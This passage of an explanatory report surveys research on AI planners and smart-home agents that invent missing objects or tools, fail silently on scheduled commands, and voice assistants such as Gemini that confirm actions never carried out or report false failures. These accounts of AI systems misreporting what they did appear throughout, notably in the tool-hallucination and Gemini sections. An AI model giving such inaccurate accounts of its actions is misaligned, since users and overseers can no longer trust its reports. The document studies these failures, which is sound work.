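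The difference likely arises because a model can delete a distractor and still have a plan. Under contradiction, deleting the missing objects leaves no plan, so the model has to return an empty answer.

Adding images to the text description helped a little. Three small vision-language models named 30% to 41% of the distractors when given a text description of the scene, 32% to 47% with only an image, and 24% to 36% with both. The researchers didn't try images with the other three changes because that would have meant rebuilding the simulated rooms.

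A later method, *3D-VCD* (2026), contrasts the model's predictions for the true scene with its predictions for a distorted version as the model generates text, to suppress words that don't depend on what is really there. On HEAL's distractor prompts, it cut invented states from 16.45% to 5.0% for Qwen 14B, but invented objects only from 4.13% to 3.55%. These prompts all have a valid plan, so the result doesn't show whether the method would help a model recognise that no plan exists.

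### Planners in 2026

In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with 1,250 photographs from robotics datasets and 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as given. In 1,250 of these instructions, the user asks for something that isn't in the picture, such as a rubber duck. A response counts as abstaining if the model refuses, asks for clarification or otherwise avoids giving a concrete plan.

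When the object was missing, Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained 75.2% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 59.4%, Llama 4 Maverick 47.7%, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 31.7%, Qwen 3.5 27B 23.2% and GPT-5.4 10.4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best despite being one of the oldest models tested, and it abstained more than twice as often as Google's specialised robotics model. Size made little difference for GPT-5.4, whose two smaller versions scored 12.7% and 9.8%.

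An analysis of GPT-5.4's failures across all types of instruction found many of the same errors that HEAL had found in older models. In 430 cases the model invented a target, such as a red card beside a box. In 90 it substituted a lookalike, such as a toy apple for a real one. In 287 it proposed to search for the object and then continue with the task. Whether these searches count as failures is debatable, because a photograph shows only part of a room and looking around is a sensible first step. But even if all 287 came from requests involving missing objects, they would account for only about a quarter of GPT-5.4's 1,120 failures on such requests.

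Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the scene descriptions used to label objects as absent, so its perception errors carried over into the labels. This may have favoured Claude slightly.

A robot in a real building has no complete list of the objects there, so it has to search to establish that one is missing. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with simulated robots that have to go to a named room, look for an object and either find it or report that it isn't there. Requests that name the wrong room are probably common, since an older psychology experiment cited in the paper found that people misremember where an object is about one time in seven.

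The score rewards reaching the room, making the right decision, and searching thoroughly but efficiently. A conventionally trained navigation system scored 4.2 out of 100, two agents based on language models scored 1.0 and 1.5, and the researchers' own system scored 6.1. Simply adding a "not found" option could make a robot give up before it had searched the room, the opposite of the error in HEAL.

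Some robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements without writing a plan that anyone could check. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a robot that had learned to pick up a bottle of salad dressing still reached for the bottle's usual place and grasped the air after the researchers removed it. The robot made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a meaningless string such as "xxx", so it was apparently repeating a memorised routine.

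A robot's failure to complete an impossible task can be mistaken for caution. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) compared eight vision-language-action models (VLAs) on valid tasks and on versions with a false premise, such as an absent object or an impossible action. The false premises reduced completion of the original task by 17.3 to 56.2 percentage points. But when a robot completed the valid task and failed the false-premise version, it often still headed for the original target, and its early movements stayed close to its normal path. Instructing the models to check the premise first did not reliably help, and some then did worse on valid tasks.

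### Why models carry on

The reasoning of the small distilled models in HEAL suggests that models at least sometimes detect that an object is missing and still plan to use it. In its reasoning, the R1 version of Llama observed that the washing machine wasn't listed, called this a problem, and then decided that the machine might be in the scene after all. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that, outside robotics, reasoning models similarly represent internally whether a question can be answered, but often fail to decline when it can't.

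Another explanation is that the models weren't told they could decline. The standard prompt in Yeke and colleagues' test instructs the model to respond with what it would do to complete the task, and doesn't mention refusing. The researchers then described abstention as a valid response and added examples to the prompt for a subset of 1,000 instructions. Abstention rose from 18.2% to 93.6% for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and from 15.4% to 88.6% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

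This is good evidence that the default prompt caused much of the problem, but it does not show that the models had become good at judging feasibility. Every instruction in the benchmark calls for abstention, so the scores don't measure needless refusals, a problem also seen in the smart-home tests.

A possible reason models need permission is that training and evaluation reward guessing, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses will score higher than one that refuses when unsure. Their argument concerns statements of fact, but it applies easily to planning, where most benchmarks contain only tasks that can be done. It explains the general tendency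 to guess better than the large differences between models, such as the gap between 75.2% and 10.4% above.

### Whether reasoning makes it worse

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) found in *The Reasoning Trap* that models that think before they act are less likely to notice a missing software tool, although thinking should give a model more chance to notice a missing object. They wrote two requests for each of 296 tools and never provided the tool. In one setting, the model had no tools and the user asked for one by name. In the other, it had only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A second model, DeepSeek-R1, judged whether each response invented a tool, misused the irrelevant one or made up an answer. For example, Qwen2.5-7B claimed to have used a restaurant-address tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

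The table shows the hallucination rates in percent for several pairs of models.

| Comparison | No tool: before → after | Irrelevant tool: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to reason before calling tools | 34.8 → 90.2 | 54.7 → 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to call tools without reasoning | 34.8 → 41.4 | 54.7 → 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, compared with R1-distilled version | 34.8 → 74.3 | 54.7 → 78.7 |
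| Qwen3-32B, thinking switched on | 5.1 → 8.8 | 46.6 → 50.7 |
| Kimi-K2, compared with its reasoning version | 1.0 → 4.4 | 15.5 → 21.3 |

Training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems that involved no tools also raised the rates, so the effect isn't only a learned habit of calling tools. Its size varies greatly. The large increases come from a small model under one training method, while a large model such as Kimi-K2 went from very few errors to slightly more.

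The first two rows are the most direct evidence that reasoning itself is responsible, because the two training runs differed only in whether the model had to reason. But the reasoning version also improved far more on ordinary tool tasks. Its score rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while the other version reached only 0.28, so some of the extra hallucination may come from learning tool use more thoroughly. The distilled models are an even weaker comparison because they differ from the originals in all of their later training. The test also covers only single steps, and its prompt for the irrelevant-tool setting includes instructions for calling functions but not the option to decline.

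Remedies had a limited effect on the model in the first row. Instructing it not to use any tool that hadn't been provided lowered its no-tool rate from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of good and bad responses lowered the rate to 55.8%, but the score on ordinary tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34. The instruction may have been much less effective than Yeke and colleagues' prompt because it prohibited one response without offering another, or because earlier training had made the habit too strong for an instruction to change.

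HEAL's distilled models give only partial support. The R1 version of Llama did worse than Llama 3 8B under contradiction in VirtualHome (57.1% against 38.5%). But it also invented far more objects when nothing was wrong with the scene, so it may just be a worse planner. The R1 version of Qwen did worse in VirtualHome but better in BEHAVIOR (46.4% against 63.1%).

Gemini 2.5 Flash allows a cleaner comparison because it was run with thinking both on and off. In VirtualHome, thinking lowered the hallucination rate for distractors and synonyms, where a valid plan exists. But it raised the rate from 14.4% to 22.4% for removed objects and from 18.4% to 36.0% for contradictions, where the right response is no plan.

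*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that training models to reason worsened their ability to abstain by 24% on average across 20 datasets, which include unanswerable and underspecified questions. In tests with Yeke and colleagues' photographs, raising GPT-5.4 Mini's reasoning effort from none to high reduced its abstention rate for missing objects from 12.7% to 4.6%.

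Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) provide the main evidence against a general rule in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*. They created 1,036 infeasible tasks by taking tasks that agents could complete and removing a tool that every successful run had used. Human reviewers checked a sample and agreed that about 95% were impossible. The share of cases in which agents wrongly continued ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. Reasoning reduced this error from 75.7% to 61.1% in one mid-sized Qwen3.5 model and from 72.4% to 57.8% in another.

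The difference may come from what the prompt asks for. Cheng and colleagues told every agent to judge whether the task was feasible before starting, and to reply with a stop signal if it wasn't. HEAL asks for a goal, and Yeke and colleagues' standard prompt asks for a course of action. Reasoning might help a model do whatever the prompt asks, whether that is producing a plan or noticing that a tool is missing. This idea also fits the results when one model planned and another executed. The best pair wrongly continued in only 2.6% of cases, although that figure again comes from infeasible tasks alone.

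The largest Qwen3.5 model is an exception. Reasoning raised its error rate from 40.0% to 44.7%, even though the prompt asked about feasibility. Its responses without reasoning tended to be brief statements that it had no suitable tool, while it was more likely to suggest outside services the user could try when it used reasoning.

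## Scheduled commands that fail without an error message

Users often ask an agent to do something later, such as turn on the heating at six or start the dryer once the washing machine has finished. By the time such a command runs, the agent has already confirmed it and finished its work. If the command then fails, the agent may never detect the failure, and the user discovers it when, for example, the room is still cold.

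Seo, Yang and colleagues built *SimuHome*, a simulated home with a set of test tasks, partly to study such requests. They posted it in September 2025 and revised it in 2026. Scheduling was the hardest type of task for the 18 models they tested. Newer models still struggle with scheduling. Automations were also the weakest category for the best models in *SMH-Bench*.

### A simulated home with a clock

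SimuHome follows Matter, an industry standard for how smart-home devices communicate. Matter groups a device's settings and commands into clusters. An air purifier, for example, has one cluster for switching it on and off and another for its fan. The agent has to name the right cluster in each command.

The simulator advances in steps of 0.1 seconds. In each step, it moves machines such as dishwashers along in their cycles, updates the conditions in each room, and starts any scheduled job that is due. Temperature, humidity and dust change gradually. The program adds the effects of all running devices to the current value, which gives an intermediate value *x*, and then pulls *x* back towards the room's normal value *b*:

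new value = *x* + α × 0.1 × (*b* − *x*)

The constant α determines how quickly the room returns to normal. With the default constants, once the devices stop, half of any difference from the normal value disappears in about 58 minutes for temperature, 69 seconds for humidity and 7 seconds for dust. Seo and colleagues wanted the effects to go in the right direction, not to be physically accurate, and users of the simulator can change the constants.

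The 600 tasks, or episodes, cover six kinds of request. Each kind has a feasible and an infeasible version, with 50 episodes of each. An infeasible schedule contradicts itself about time. For example, the user asks for a light to come on in eight minutes but gives a clock time that is not eight minutes away. For feasible schedules, the simulator jumps ahead to the due time and checks whether the devices are in the right state. The table shows success rates in percent, with the feasible version first.

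| Request | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about the home | 98 / 82 | 96 / 78 | 100 / 94 |
| Implied wish ("the kitchen feels dry") | 44 / 44 | 60 / 56 | 80 / 50 |
| Direct command | 84 / 88 | 76 / 72 | 86 / 92 |
| Schedule for a set time | 50 / 12 | 44 / 94 | 60 / 100 |
| Schedule tied to a device finishing | 46 / 34 | 60 / 76 | 72 / 92 |
| Schedule that coordinates several devices | 34 / 32 | 46 / 50 | 56 / 44 |

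These models are now old, and with 50 episodes per category, a gap of a few points means little. But the gap between direct commands and schedules is large for all three models. Both categories use the same devices and commands, so something about scheduling must cause the difference.

### A fan command that arrives too late to correct

Suppose a user asks for the living-room air purifier to run at 40% when the dishwasher finishes. It is 18:30. The agent reads the dishwasher's countdown, finds 42 minutes left, and works out that the job should start at 19:12. It then registers the job, shown here in simplified form:

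```
{
  "name": "schedule_workflow",
  "arguments": {
    "start_time": "2026-03-01 19:12:00",
    "steps": [
      { "device": "living_room_air_purifier_1",
        "setting": "fan_percent", "value": 40 }
    ]
  }
}
```

The scheduler returns a success message when it registers the job, and the agent tells the user that the purifier will start when the dishes are done. At 19:12, the purifier rejects the fan-speed command because it is off. The agent has already finished by then and has received only the success message.

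This result has two possible causes. The purifier may have been off all along, in which case the model made an error by forgetting a step. Or the plan may have been valid when the agent made it, with the purifier on at 18:30, and someone switched the purifier off at seven. Setting the purifier to "on" before setting the fan would prevent both failures. That command is idempotent, so it does no harm if the purifier is already running.

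If the user had asked for the fan at once, the agent would have received the rejection within the same conversation, switched the purifier on and tried again. The scheduler can't return that rejection when the agent schedules the command, because it checks only that it can register the job. Seo and colleagues designed it this way because real platforms can't predict at 18:30 what state the home will be in at 19:12. They also warned the agents in the prompt that a success message from the scheduler doesn't guarantee that the steps will work.

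### How much an error message helps

In more than 40% of the successful episodes with feasible direct commands, the agent made an invalid call and then corrected it. A high score on direct commands therefore doesn't show that a model knows how to operate the devices, since it often tries something, reads the error and tries something else. This doesn't work when the error comes after the agent has finished, as it can with a scheduled command.

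GPT-4.1 failed 85 of the 150 feasible schedules. In 34 cases, it chose the wrong device or command or left out a necessary step, as with the purifier. In 21, it miscalculated a time, and in 16 the plan was incomplete or in the wrong order. In the other 14, it misread the home or the user's intention. In direct control, an error message would have exposed some of the 34 mistakes. The 21 timing mistakes never produce an error, because the command is valid and only the hour is wrong.

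Contradictory requests also fail without an error message. GPT-4.1 mishandled 44 of the 50 infeasible requests to schedule a job for a set time. In 40 of them, it scheduled the job without noticing the contradiction, although its instructions said to stop and explain any conflict. When the user asked directly for a device that didn't exist, it failed only six times, and each time it had noticed that the device was missing. The agent can check a device list to see that a heater is absent, but no tool tells it when two times in a request contradict each other.

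Seo and colleagues then tested whether GPT-4.1 could correct its failed schedules. In one experiment, the simulator activated the agent every five minutes until the job ran, and the agent could inspect the home, cancel the job and write a new one. The agent also received a prompt to check the home immediately after the job ran, but nobody told it whether the job had worked. In another, the simulator checked at the scheduled time whether the devices were in the intended state, and a simulated user told the agent if any were not.

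| Schedule | Failures | Recovered by checking its own work | Recovered after notice of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set time | 25 | 2 (8.0%) | 15 (60.0%) |
| Tied to a device finishing | 27 | 5 (18.5%) | 15 (55.6%) |
| Several devices coordinated | 33 | 0 (0.0%) | 22 (66.7%) |

The agent was also slow to check its own work, averaging 64 steps per episode on set-time schedules, compared with about 7 when it received a notice. It could see the state of the home in both experiments, but it mostly looked at wrong results without recognising them as wrong, like the models in *MIRAGE-Bench* that carried on after a failed action.

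Seo and colleagues call the 55–67% an upper bound because the notice came from an oracle, a part of the simulator with access to what the user wanted. A second reason is probably that once the due time has passed, the agent can send the command and no longer has to calculate anything. That would explain why coordinated schedules, where timing mistakes were most common, had the best recovery rate.

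But some failures can be detected without knowing what the user meant. When the purifier rejects the fan command at 19:12, the hub that sent the command receives the rejection and could pass it on to the agent or the user. Detection requires knowing the user's intent only when every command runs normally but at the wrong time or on the wrong device.

Training on successful runs helped less than telling the model about failures. Seo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 204 successful runs by GPT-5.1. The fine-tuned model's success rate on requests with contradictory set times rose from 14% to 32%, but its success rates on the three kinds of feasible schedule changed by only +8, +6 and −4 points, each a difference of at most four episodes. Refusals follow much the same pattern every time, while each feasible schedule needs its own calculation.

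### Checking before the light has settled

Checking a command's result too soon can also be misleading. GPT-4.1 scored 44% on implied wishes, while the smaller GPT-4.1 mini scored 62%. GPT-4.1 scored lower partly because it set lights to fade over two or three seconds, although no user had asked for a fade, and the simulator checked the result immediately. When Seo and colleagues allowed three seconds before the check, GPT-4.1 also scored 62%, so 9 of its 28 failures were lights that were still fading to the right setting.

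An agent that checks a device's state too early can wrongly report that a command failed. It may then repeat the command, which is harmless for "set to 40%" but not for "dim by another 20%".

In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with real lights. They took light commands that succeed in SimuHome, ran them in an occupied home controlled by Home Assistant, and pointed a camera at the lamps. They first checked that the camera could tell "on" from "off" in the available daylight, and discarded sessions in which it couldn't.

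All 240 trials had passed in the simulator. In the real home, the camera recorded 42 trials in which the light had not yet changed when it was checked, and the software reported the wrong state in 20. In all 42, the command was to switch a light off and the check came within a quarter of a second. Once the lights had settled, there were no failures. In another 32 trials, a live agent read the state as its command returned, and it got the old state every time.

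For a lamp, waiting about a second before the readback would have been enough, or a few seconds if the lamp fades. But no single delay suits every device. A working heater won't have warmed the room after three seconds. SimuHome handles this by checking only whether the temperature has moved in the intended direction, and a real agent could do the same.

Waiting also doesn't help if the reported device state is unreliable. In a second home, Zhan and colleagues found software that displayed a device's new state 50 to 500 milliseconds before the device changed. In the first home, a television that someone had switched on by other means still appeared as off, in two cases for at least about 160 seconds.

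### Better answers that take longer

GPT-5.1 outscored GPT-4.1 on almost everything in SimuHome, but it took far longer. These are success rates and average times per episode.

| Request | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct command | 84% in 23 s | 86% in 79 s |
| Implied wish | 44% in 24 s | 80% in 109 s |
| Schedule tied to a device finishing | 46% in 29 s | 72% in 135 s |
| Contradictory set time | 12% in 12 s | 100% in 14 s |

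The benefit of the extra time varies greatly with the type of command. On direct commands, GPT-5.1 took almost an extra minute and solved only one more episode out of 50. On schedules tied to another device, it solved 13 more, and a user who wants something to happen after the dishwasher finishes can usually wait two more minutes. On contradictory times, the improvement was very large and took about one extra second, presumably because the agent could spot the problem and stop before using many tools.

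When there is a deadline, reporting success and time separately, as SimuHome does, can make slow reasoning look more useful than it is. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) illustrates this with an example. Suppose a model's answers are worth 0.2 more on average than a safe default action, and half of them arrive in time. Multiplying the two suggests a gain of 0.1. But the model may answer easy cases quickly and think longest about those where its answer matters most. If on-time answers gain 0.05 and late ones would have gained 0.35, the actual gain is half of 0.05, or 0.025.

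This pattern appeared in 1,200 simulated laboratory decisions about whether to accept or reject a sample. With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, Claude Haiku 5.5's late answers would have gained about 0.25 each if they had arrived in time, while those that did arrive in time gained about 0.05. Reasoning had greatly improved the same model's decisions in an earlier test without a deadline, but here it delivered less than half the value of answering directly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 already made good decisions without reasoning first, and it showed no detectable loss from reasoning under the deadline. The conflict between speed and quality may therefore shrink as fast answers improve.

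Many agent tests stop the clock while the model thinks, which hides the problem. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) keeps the clock running in a simulated phone with email, a calendar and other apps. One task is to message some colleagues and order a cab if nobody has replied after three minutes. GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting had the best overall score, 42%, but failed on the time-sensitive tasks. *ARE* (2025), which describes the platform *Gaia2* runs on, reports that the models best at search and multi-step work were systematically worse when time mattered.

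Several projects try to combine speed with careful thought. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) runs two models in parallel, one that plans at length and one that acts before the situation changes. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) trains an agent in a slow environment first and gradually increases the time pressure. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) does the slow thinking between attempts. These projects mainly use games, where the time pressure is constant. A home schedule allows more time. A fast model could register the purifier job at 18:30, and a slower one would have 42 minutes to check it.

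### Rehearsing the schedule in a simulator

Seo and colleagues propose using SimuHome itself for that check. Before committing to a schedule, the agent would run it in a sped-up simulation of the home. In the purifier example, the simulation would jump to 19:12, the simulated purifier would reject the fan command, and the agent would add the missing step while the dishwasher was still running. Repeating the simulation periodically would catch problems that arise later. They argue for this in an appendix but don't report an experiment testing it.

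Rehearsal should work well for rejected commands, because the agent sees the error immediately instead of later, and agents are good at correcting immediate errors. It should help less with wrong times. A command scheduled for the wrong hour runs without an error in the simulator too, so the agent would have to recognise from the result that it isn't what the user wanted. GPT-4.1 could rarely do this with the actual result, and a simulated result is unlikely to be much easier to interpret, although a stronger model might manage it.

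The rehearsal also depends on an accurate model of the home, including the current state of each device. If the software still lists a television as off after someone has switched it on, the copy will start with the television in the wrong state. Tools such as *S5-HES Agent* (2026) can generate a simulated home from a written description, but a description doesn't show which devices are on at 18:30.

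The simulated physics must also match the real room. With SimuHome's default constants, a steamy bathroom gets halfway back to normal humidity in 69 seconds. If a real bathroom takes 20 minutes, a schedule that turns the fan off far too early would pass the rehearsal. Someone would have to fit the constants to each room and refit them when the seasons change or a door stays open.

People and other automations are even harder to predict. A simulation run at 18:30 can't account for a resident who switches the purifier off at 19:00, unless the agent runs it again after that. It is simpler to read the device's state when the job runs. Google's *Example automations on iOS* includes a rule that checks whether a device is off and sends the command to turn it on only if it is. Researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign built SafeHome, a program for the home hub that prevents routines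 from interfering with each other and accounts for device failures.

Comparing two simulators doesn't solve the accuracy problem. Zhan and colleagues replayed 160 of their light trials with S5-HES as a second simulator, and it agreed with SimuHome on every case that both could evaluate. Both marked trials as successful when the camera had shown the light still on. The study is the most direct test of SimuHome against a real home so far, but it covers immediate light commands, not schedules. Every light ended up in the right state, which is encouraging for rehearsal because a schedule usually depends on the final state, not on the first quarter of a second.

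The best evidence on rehearsal itself comes from laboratory robots. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that keeps a continuously updated digital copy of the lab. Before any command reaches the robot, the system rehearses it in a clone of that copy, skipping through the waiting periods, and blocks it if a step is impossible. In one experiment with coloured dyes, an agent planned to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The simulation rejected the move because the tips span 72.0 mm and the trough is 71.2 mm long, and the agent decided to mix the dye with seven tips instead.

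The new plan passed the rehearsal and then spoiled the measurements. Mixing had left a film of dye inside the seven tips, so their samples received about 40% more dye than intended, while the dry eighth tip delivered the right amount and appeared to be faulty. The simulation tracks volumes and positions but not films of liquid. The agent found the cause only by running further tests on the real equipment, including one in which it left a different tip dry. These case studies show that rehearsal can catch an impossible step in practice, and that a plan can pass and still fail because of something the simulation leaves out. They have no comparison group, so they can't show how many errors rehearsal prevents.

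SimuHome also suggested letting agents learn by trial and error in a simulator. *HomeFlow* (2026), from Midea, does this with a small model, Qwen3-8B. Training on successful examples brought its success rate to 82.45%, and practice in the simulator raised it to 87.03%, slightly above GPT-5.5 at 85.80%. The test has no scheduling category, so it doesn't show whether practice helps with scheduling, where imitation failed. The simulation is also deterministic, and the paper lists delays and sensor drift in real homes as unsolved problems.

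Rehearsal might be most useful when combined with a check when the job runs. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), an agent plays puzzle games by first writing a program that predicts how the game behaves. A helper program then carries out each plan in the real game, compares every settled screen with the prediction, and stops at the first mismatch. A home hub could do something similar. If the rehearsal predicts that the purifier will be running at 40% shortly after 19:12, the hub could read the purifier's state at that time and alert the agent if it differs. This check would provide much of the notice that raised recovery to 55–67%, without an oracle. It would not help if the agent had misread the countdown and scheduled the job for 20:12, because the prediction would contain the same mistake and the home would match it.

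## Voice assistants that report the wrong outcome

Telling an agent that a command failed can help it recover, but only if the report is true. Voice assistants sometimes report that an action failed when it worked (a false failure) or that it worked when it failed (a false success). Google's Gemini, which is replacing the older Google Assistant, drew complaints about both errors in 2026.

### Two Gemini faults

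In April, some owners of Pixel and other Android phones asked Gemini for an alarm or timer and got a red circle with the words "Action failed" and a suggestion to try the Clock app instead. When they opened the app, the alarm was already set for the right time. According to PhoneArena's *Why some Pixel and Android users are experiencing alarm/timer confusion*, Gemini times out while waiting for the Clock app's confirmation, although the request usually gets through.

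Smartwatch owners had the opposite problem in September. *Wear OS users can't get Gemini to control their smart home* (McNeal, 2026) describes complaints from dozens of Reddit users that Gemini on their watches confirmed commands to lights, air conditioners and vacuum cleaners, but nothing happened. Most had a Pixel Watch, but some had Galaxy or OnePlus watches.

| | Phones, April | Watches, September |
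|---|---|---|
| Request | An alarm or timer | Lights, air conditioning and other devices |
| Gemini's report | Failure | Success |
| Real outcome | The alarm was there | Nothing happened |
| Reported cause | A timeout | None |
| Google's reported response | A "known issue", with a workaround | Fixed, but possibly a different fault |

An opinion piece on PhoneArena reports that Google acknowledged the phone fault as a "known issue" and that the official workaround is to switch the Gemini Apps Activity setting off and on again, but it doesn't quote Google. The first article doesn't name a source for the timeout either. A timeout fits the symptoms well, but it isn't obvious why the workaround would make the Clock app's reply arrive sooner, since the setting mainly controls whether Google saves a user's Gemini activity.

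The fault on the watches was probably somewhere between Gemini on the watch and Google's home-control service. Gemini could control the same devices from a phone or a smart speaker, so the lamps, the hubs and the manufacturers' cloud services were fine. The Google Home app on the watch also worked, so the watch had a connection. Gemini may have confirmed the action without making any tool call, which would be a model error, or it may have made a correct call that other software dropped while returning a success status.

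Two weeks later, Horne (2026), in *Gemini’s rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto*, reported that Google said it had fixed the watch problem. But the story linked for that statement is about a Pixel Watch 5 bug. ProKazan's *Google восстановила работу Gemini на Pixel Watch 5* reports that Gemini on that watch answered every request by saying it was only a language model and couldn't help. Google confirmed that the watch was working again but gave no cause. Refusing a request is a different fault from the false confirmation McNeal described, so it's unclear whether Google ever commented on McNeal's case.

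### What a missing reply leaves open

The reported cause of the phone fault is an old problem in computer networks. A sender transmits a command and waits for an acknowledgement, a message confirming that the command arrived or ran. If none comes within a set time, the sender stops waiting, which is called a timeout. The sender can't tell from a timeout whether the command was lost on its way to the light, or the light went off and the acknowledgement was lost.

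Sending more messages doesn't remove the uncertainty. The sender could acknowledge the light's acknowledgement, but that message can get lost too, and so can any message after it. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem.

Suppose that each message has a 2% chance of getting lost, independently of the others:

```
command lost                  0.02         = 2.00%
command arrives, reply lost   0.98 × 0.02  = 1.96%
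timeout (either one)                         3.96%

share of timeouts in which the light went off:
1.96 / 3.96 = 49.5%
```

An assistant that always reports timeouts as failures, or always reports them as successes, will therefore be wrong about half the time.

The split is nearly even only because both messages are equally likely to get lost. In the phone fault, the request usually reached the Clock app and the confirmation came too late. Suppose that 0.1% of requests fail to arrive and 5% of confirmations miss the deadline (invented figures). About 5.1% of requests would then time out, and "Action failed" would be false in 98% of those cases because the alarm exists. A longer wait would reduce false reports of failure but delay reports of real ones.

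### When trying again makes it worse

Whether it is safe to resend a command after a timeout depends on the command. "Set to off" is idempotent, so sending it again changes nothing, but a second "toggle" undoes the first because each one switches the light to the opposite of its current state. Toggles are common in home equipment. The Matter standard has a toggle command alongside "on" and "off", and many TV remotes have a single power button that works the same way.

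The difference is large. Suppose that a light is on, the user wants it off, and the software tries once more after every timeout. With the same 2% loss, this is how many lights end up in the wrong state:

| Method | Wrong lights per 1,000 commands |
|---|---|
| No second attempt | 20 |
| "Toggle", sent again after a timeout | 19.6 |
| "Set to off", sent again after a timeout | 0.4 |

Repeating the toggle delivers 19.6 of the 20 lost commands, but it also turns back on 19.2 lights that the first command had turned off. The second acknowledgement arrives in 18.8 of those cases. If it confirms only that the command ran, the assistant will report success although the light is on. Without the second attempt, it would probably have reported failure although the light was off.

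Relative commands have the same weakness. In its Google Home release notes, Google (2026) suggests that users try phrases such as "Turn it up a smidge" and "Make the living room a little warmer". The software can avoid a double adjustment by reading the current setting first, say 20°C, and sending "set to 21°C". If that command times out, the software has to resend the same number. If it instead reads the thermostat again and adds another degree, it will raise the setting to 22°C if the first command had worked.

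Retrying an action that appears to have failed can duplicate it. Samsung's *Gemini multi-app function not working properly on Galaxy S26* advises customers to retry an action after a delay or failure, because this often works. The page's examples of what the function can handle include taxis and food delivery. If a food order goes through but the assistant times out before confirming it, a retry could place a second order, unless the delivery app or the customer notices before payment.

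Request identifiers prevent automatic retries from repeating an action. The sender gives each request a unique number and reuses it when retrying. The receiver stores the numbers it has already handled, along with its replies. If a number comes in again, the receiver returns the stored reply and does nothing else, so even a toggle or a food order runs only once.

This doesn't prevent duplicates when a person repeats the request. If someone reads "Action failed" and asks for the 7 o'clock alarm again, the software will normally treat that as a new request with a new number. The Clock app would have to detect the duplicate from its contents, which isn't always possible. A second identical alarm is probably a mistake, but someone cooking with two pans may want two ten-minute timers.

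### Reading the state back

A readback of the light's state is the most direct way to resolve a timeout. If the light is off, the assistant can report success, and if it's still on, the assistant can send "set to off" again. If the readback also times out, the assistant should report that the outcome is unknown.

Users can check whether an alarm was set by asking Gemini to "Show my alarms", a request listed in Google's *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities*. An assistant could run the same query before displaying an error. In the April fault, this would have found the alarm and prevented the false message, unless the query also timed out.

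A readback is accurate only if the record it reads is accurate. Large platforms keep a copy of each device's state in the cloud so that they can answer questions without contacting the device every time. The copy becomes outdated when the state changes and the update doesn't arrive, for example because someone used a wall switch that doesn't report to the platform. A readback from such a record would return the old state, like that of the television that still appeared as off in Zhan and colleagues' study.

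Stale records can also cause errors that seem unrelated to any command. In a *New York Times* test that The Indian Express republished in March 2026, the reviewer asked Alexa+, Amazon's assistant built on language models, for an alert if the back door stayed open for more than 30 minutes. The first alert was correct, but a few hours later the alarm sounded again while the door was visibly closed. The article gives no cause, but a lost message could explain the error. If the sensor reports "open" and its later "closed" report never arrives, the software will keep counting as if the door were still open.

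In November 2026, Google fixed a problem that may be an example. Gemini sometimes replied that nothing was playing when users asked it to stop their music, according to GoogleWatchBlog's *Smart Home* (2026). It may have relied on an outdated record of what the speakers were doing, or it may have checked the wrong speaker.

The readback must also check the right property. T3's *This Google Home update just made Gemini more reliable* reports that, until a fix in October, some bulbs stayed on at minimum brightness when users moved the slider in the Google Home app to 0%. Checking only the brightness might have returned the requested 0%, but checking whether the bulb was on should have revealed the error. Another October fix was for alarms and timers whose volume had dropped to zero, according to menow.fr's *Votre enceinte Google répond sans raison ?*. A list of alarms would show the correct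 time for such an alarm even though it would make no sound.

The same update fixed an error in which Gemini adjusted the wrong device. If a user asked to change the volume of a speaker in another room and Gemini couldn't find that speaker, it could change the volume of the one the user was talking to. A readback of the intended device would catch this error, and the user would at least hear it. Users might not notice a failure in the music sleep timers that Google repaired in November, because they were supposed to be asleep when the timer should have run. ID.nl's *Gemini in Google Home wordt slimmer* reports that some of these timers were never set. A check straight after the command would have found no timer.

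According to ID.nl, AI agents from other companies can now make such checks through Google Home MCP, which lets them query the state of devices as well as control them. An agent that uses it doesn't have to rely on the reply to its own command. But if the answer to its query comes from the cloud copy, that answer will include any errors in the copy.

### Confirmations that don't match the action

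Sometimes a voice assistant carries out a request correctly and has the right information, but still misreports the result. In April 2026, a user of Google's Nest Hub, a smart display, asked at 1 PM for an alarm at 4. The device set the alarm correctly and displayed 4 PM, but announced 4 AM. Android Authority's *Nest Hub bug confuses it between AM-PM, but Google is on it* (2026) quotes Google as saying it knew of the issue and had "identified a fix". The release notes for 5 May list mix-ups between AM and PM as resolved, which probably refers to this bug.

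Assistants can also confirm actions they never took. For example, PhoneArena's opinion writer shared screenshots with Gemini Live, the assistant's conversational mode, and asked it to add events from them to a calendar. Gemini had done this successfully before, but this time it reported that it had added the event when the calendar was empty. This is one person's experience, and the event may have ended up on the wrong date or in another account's calendar.

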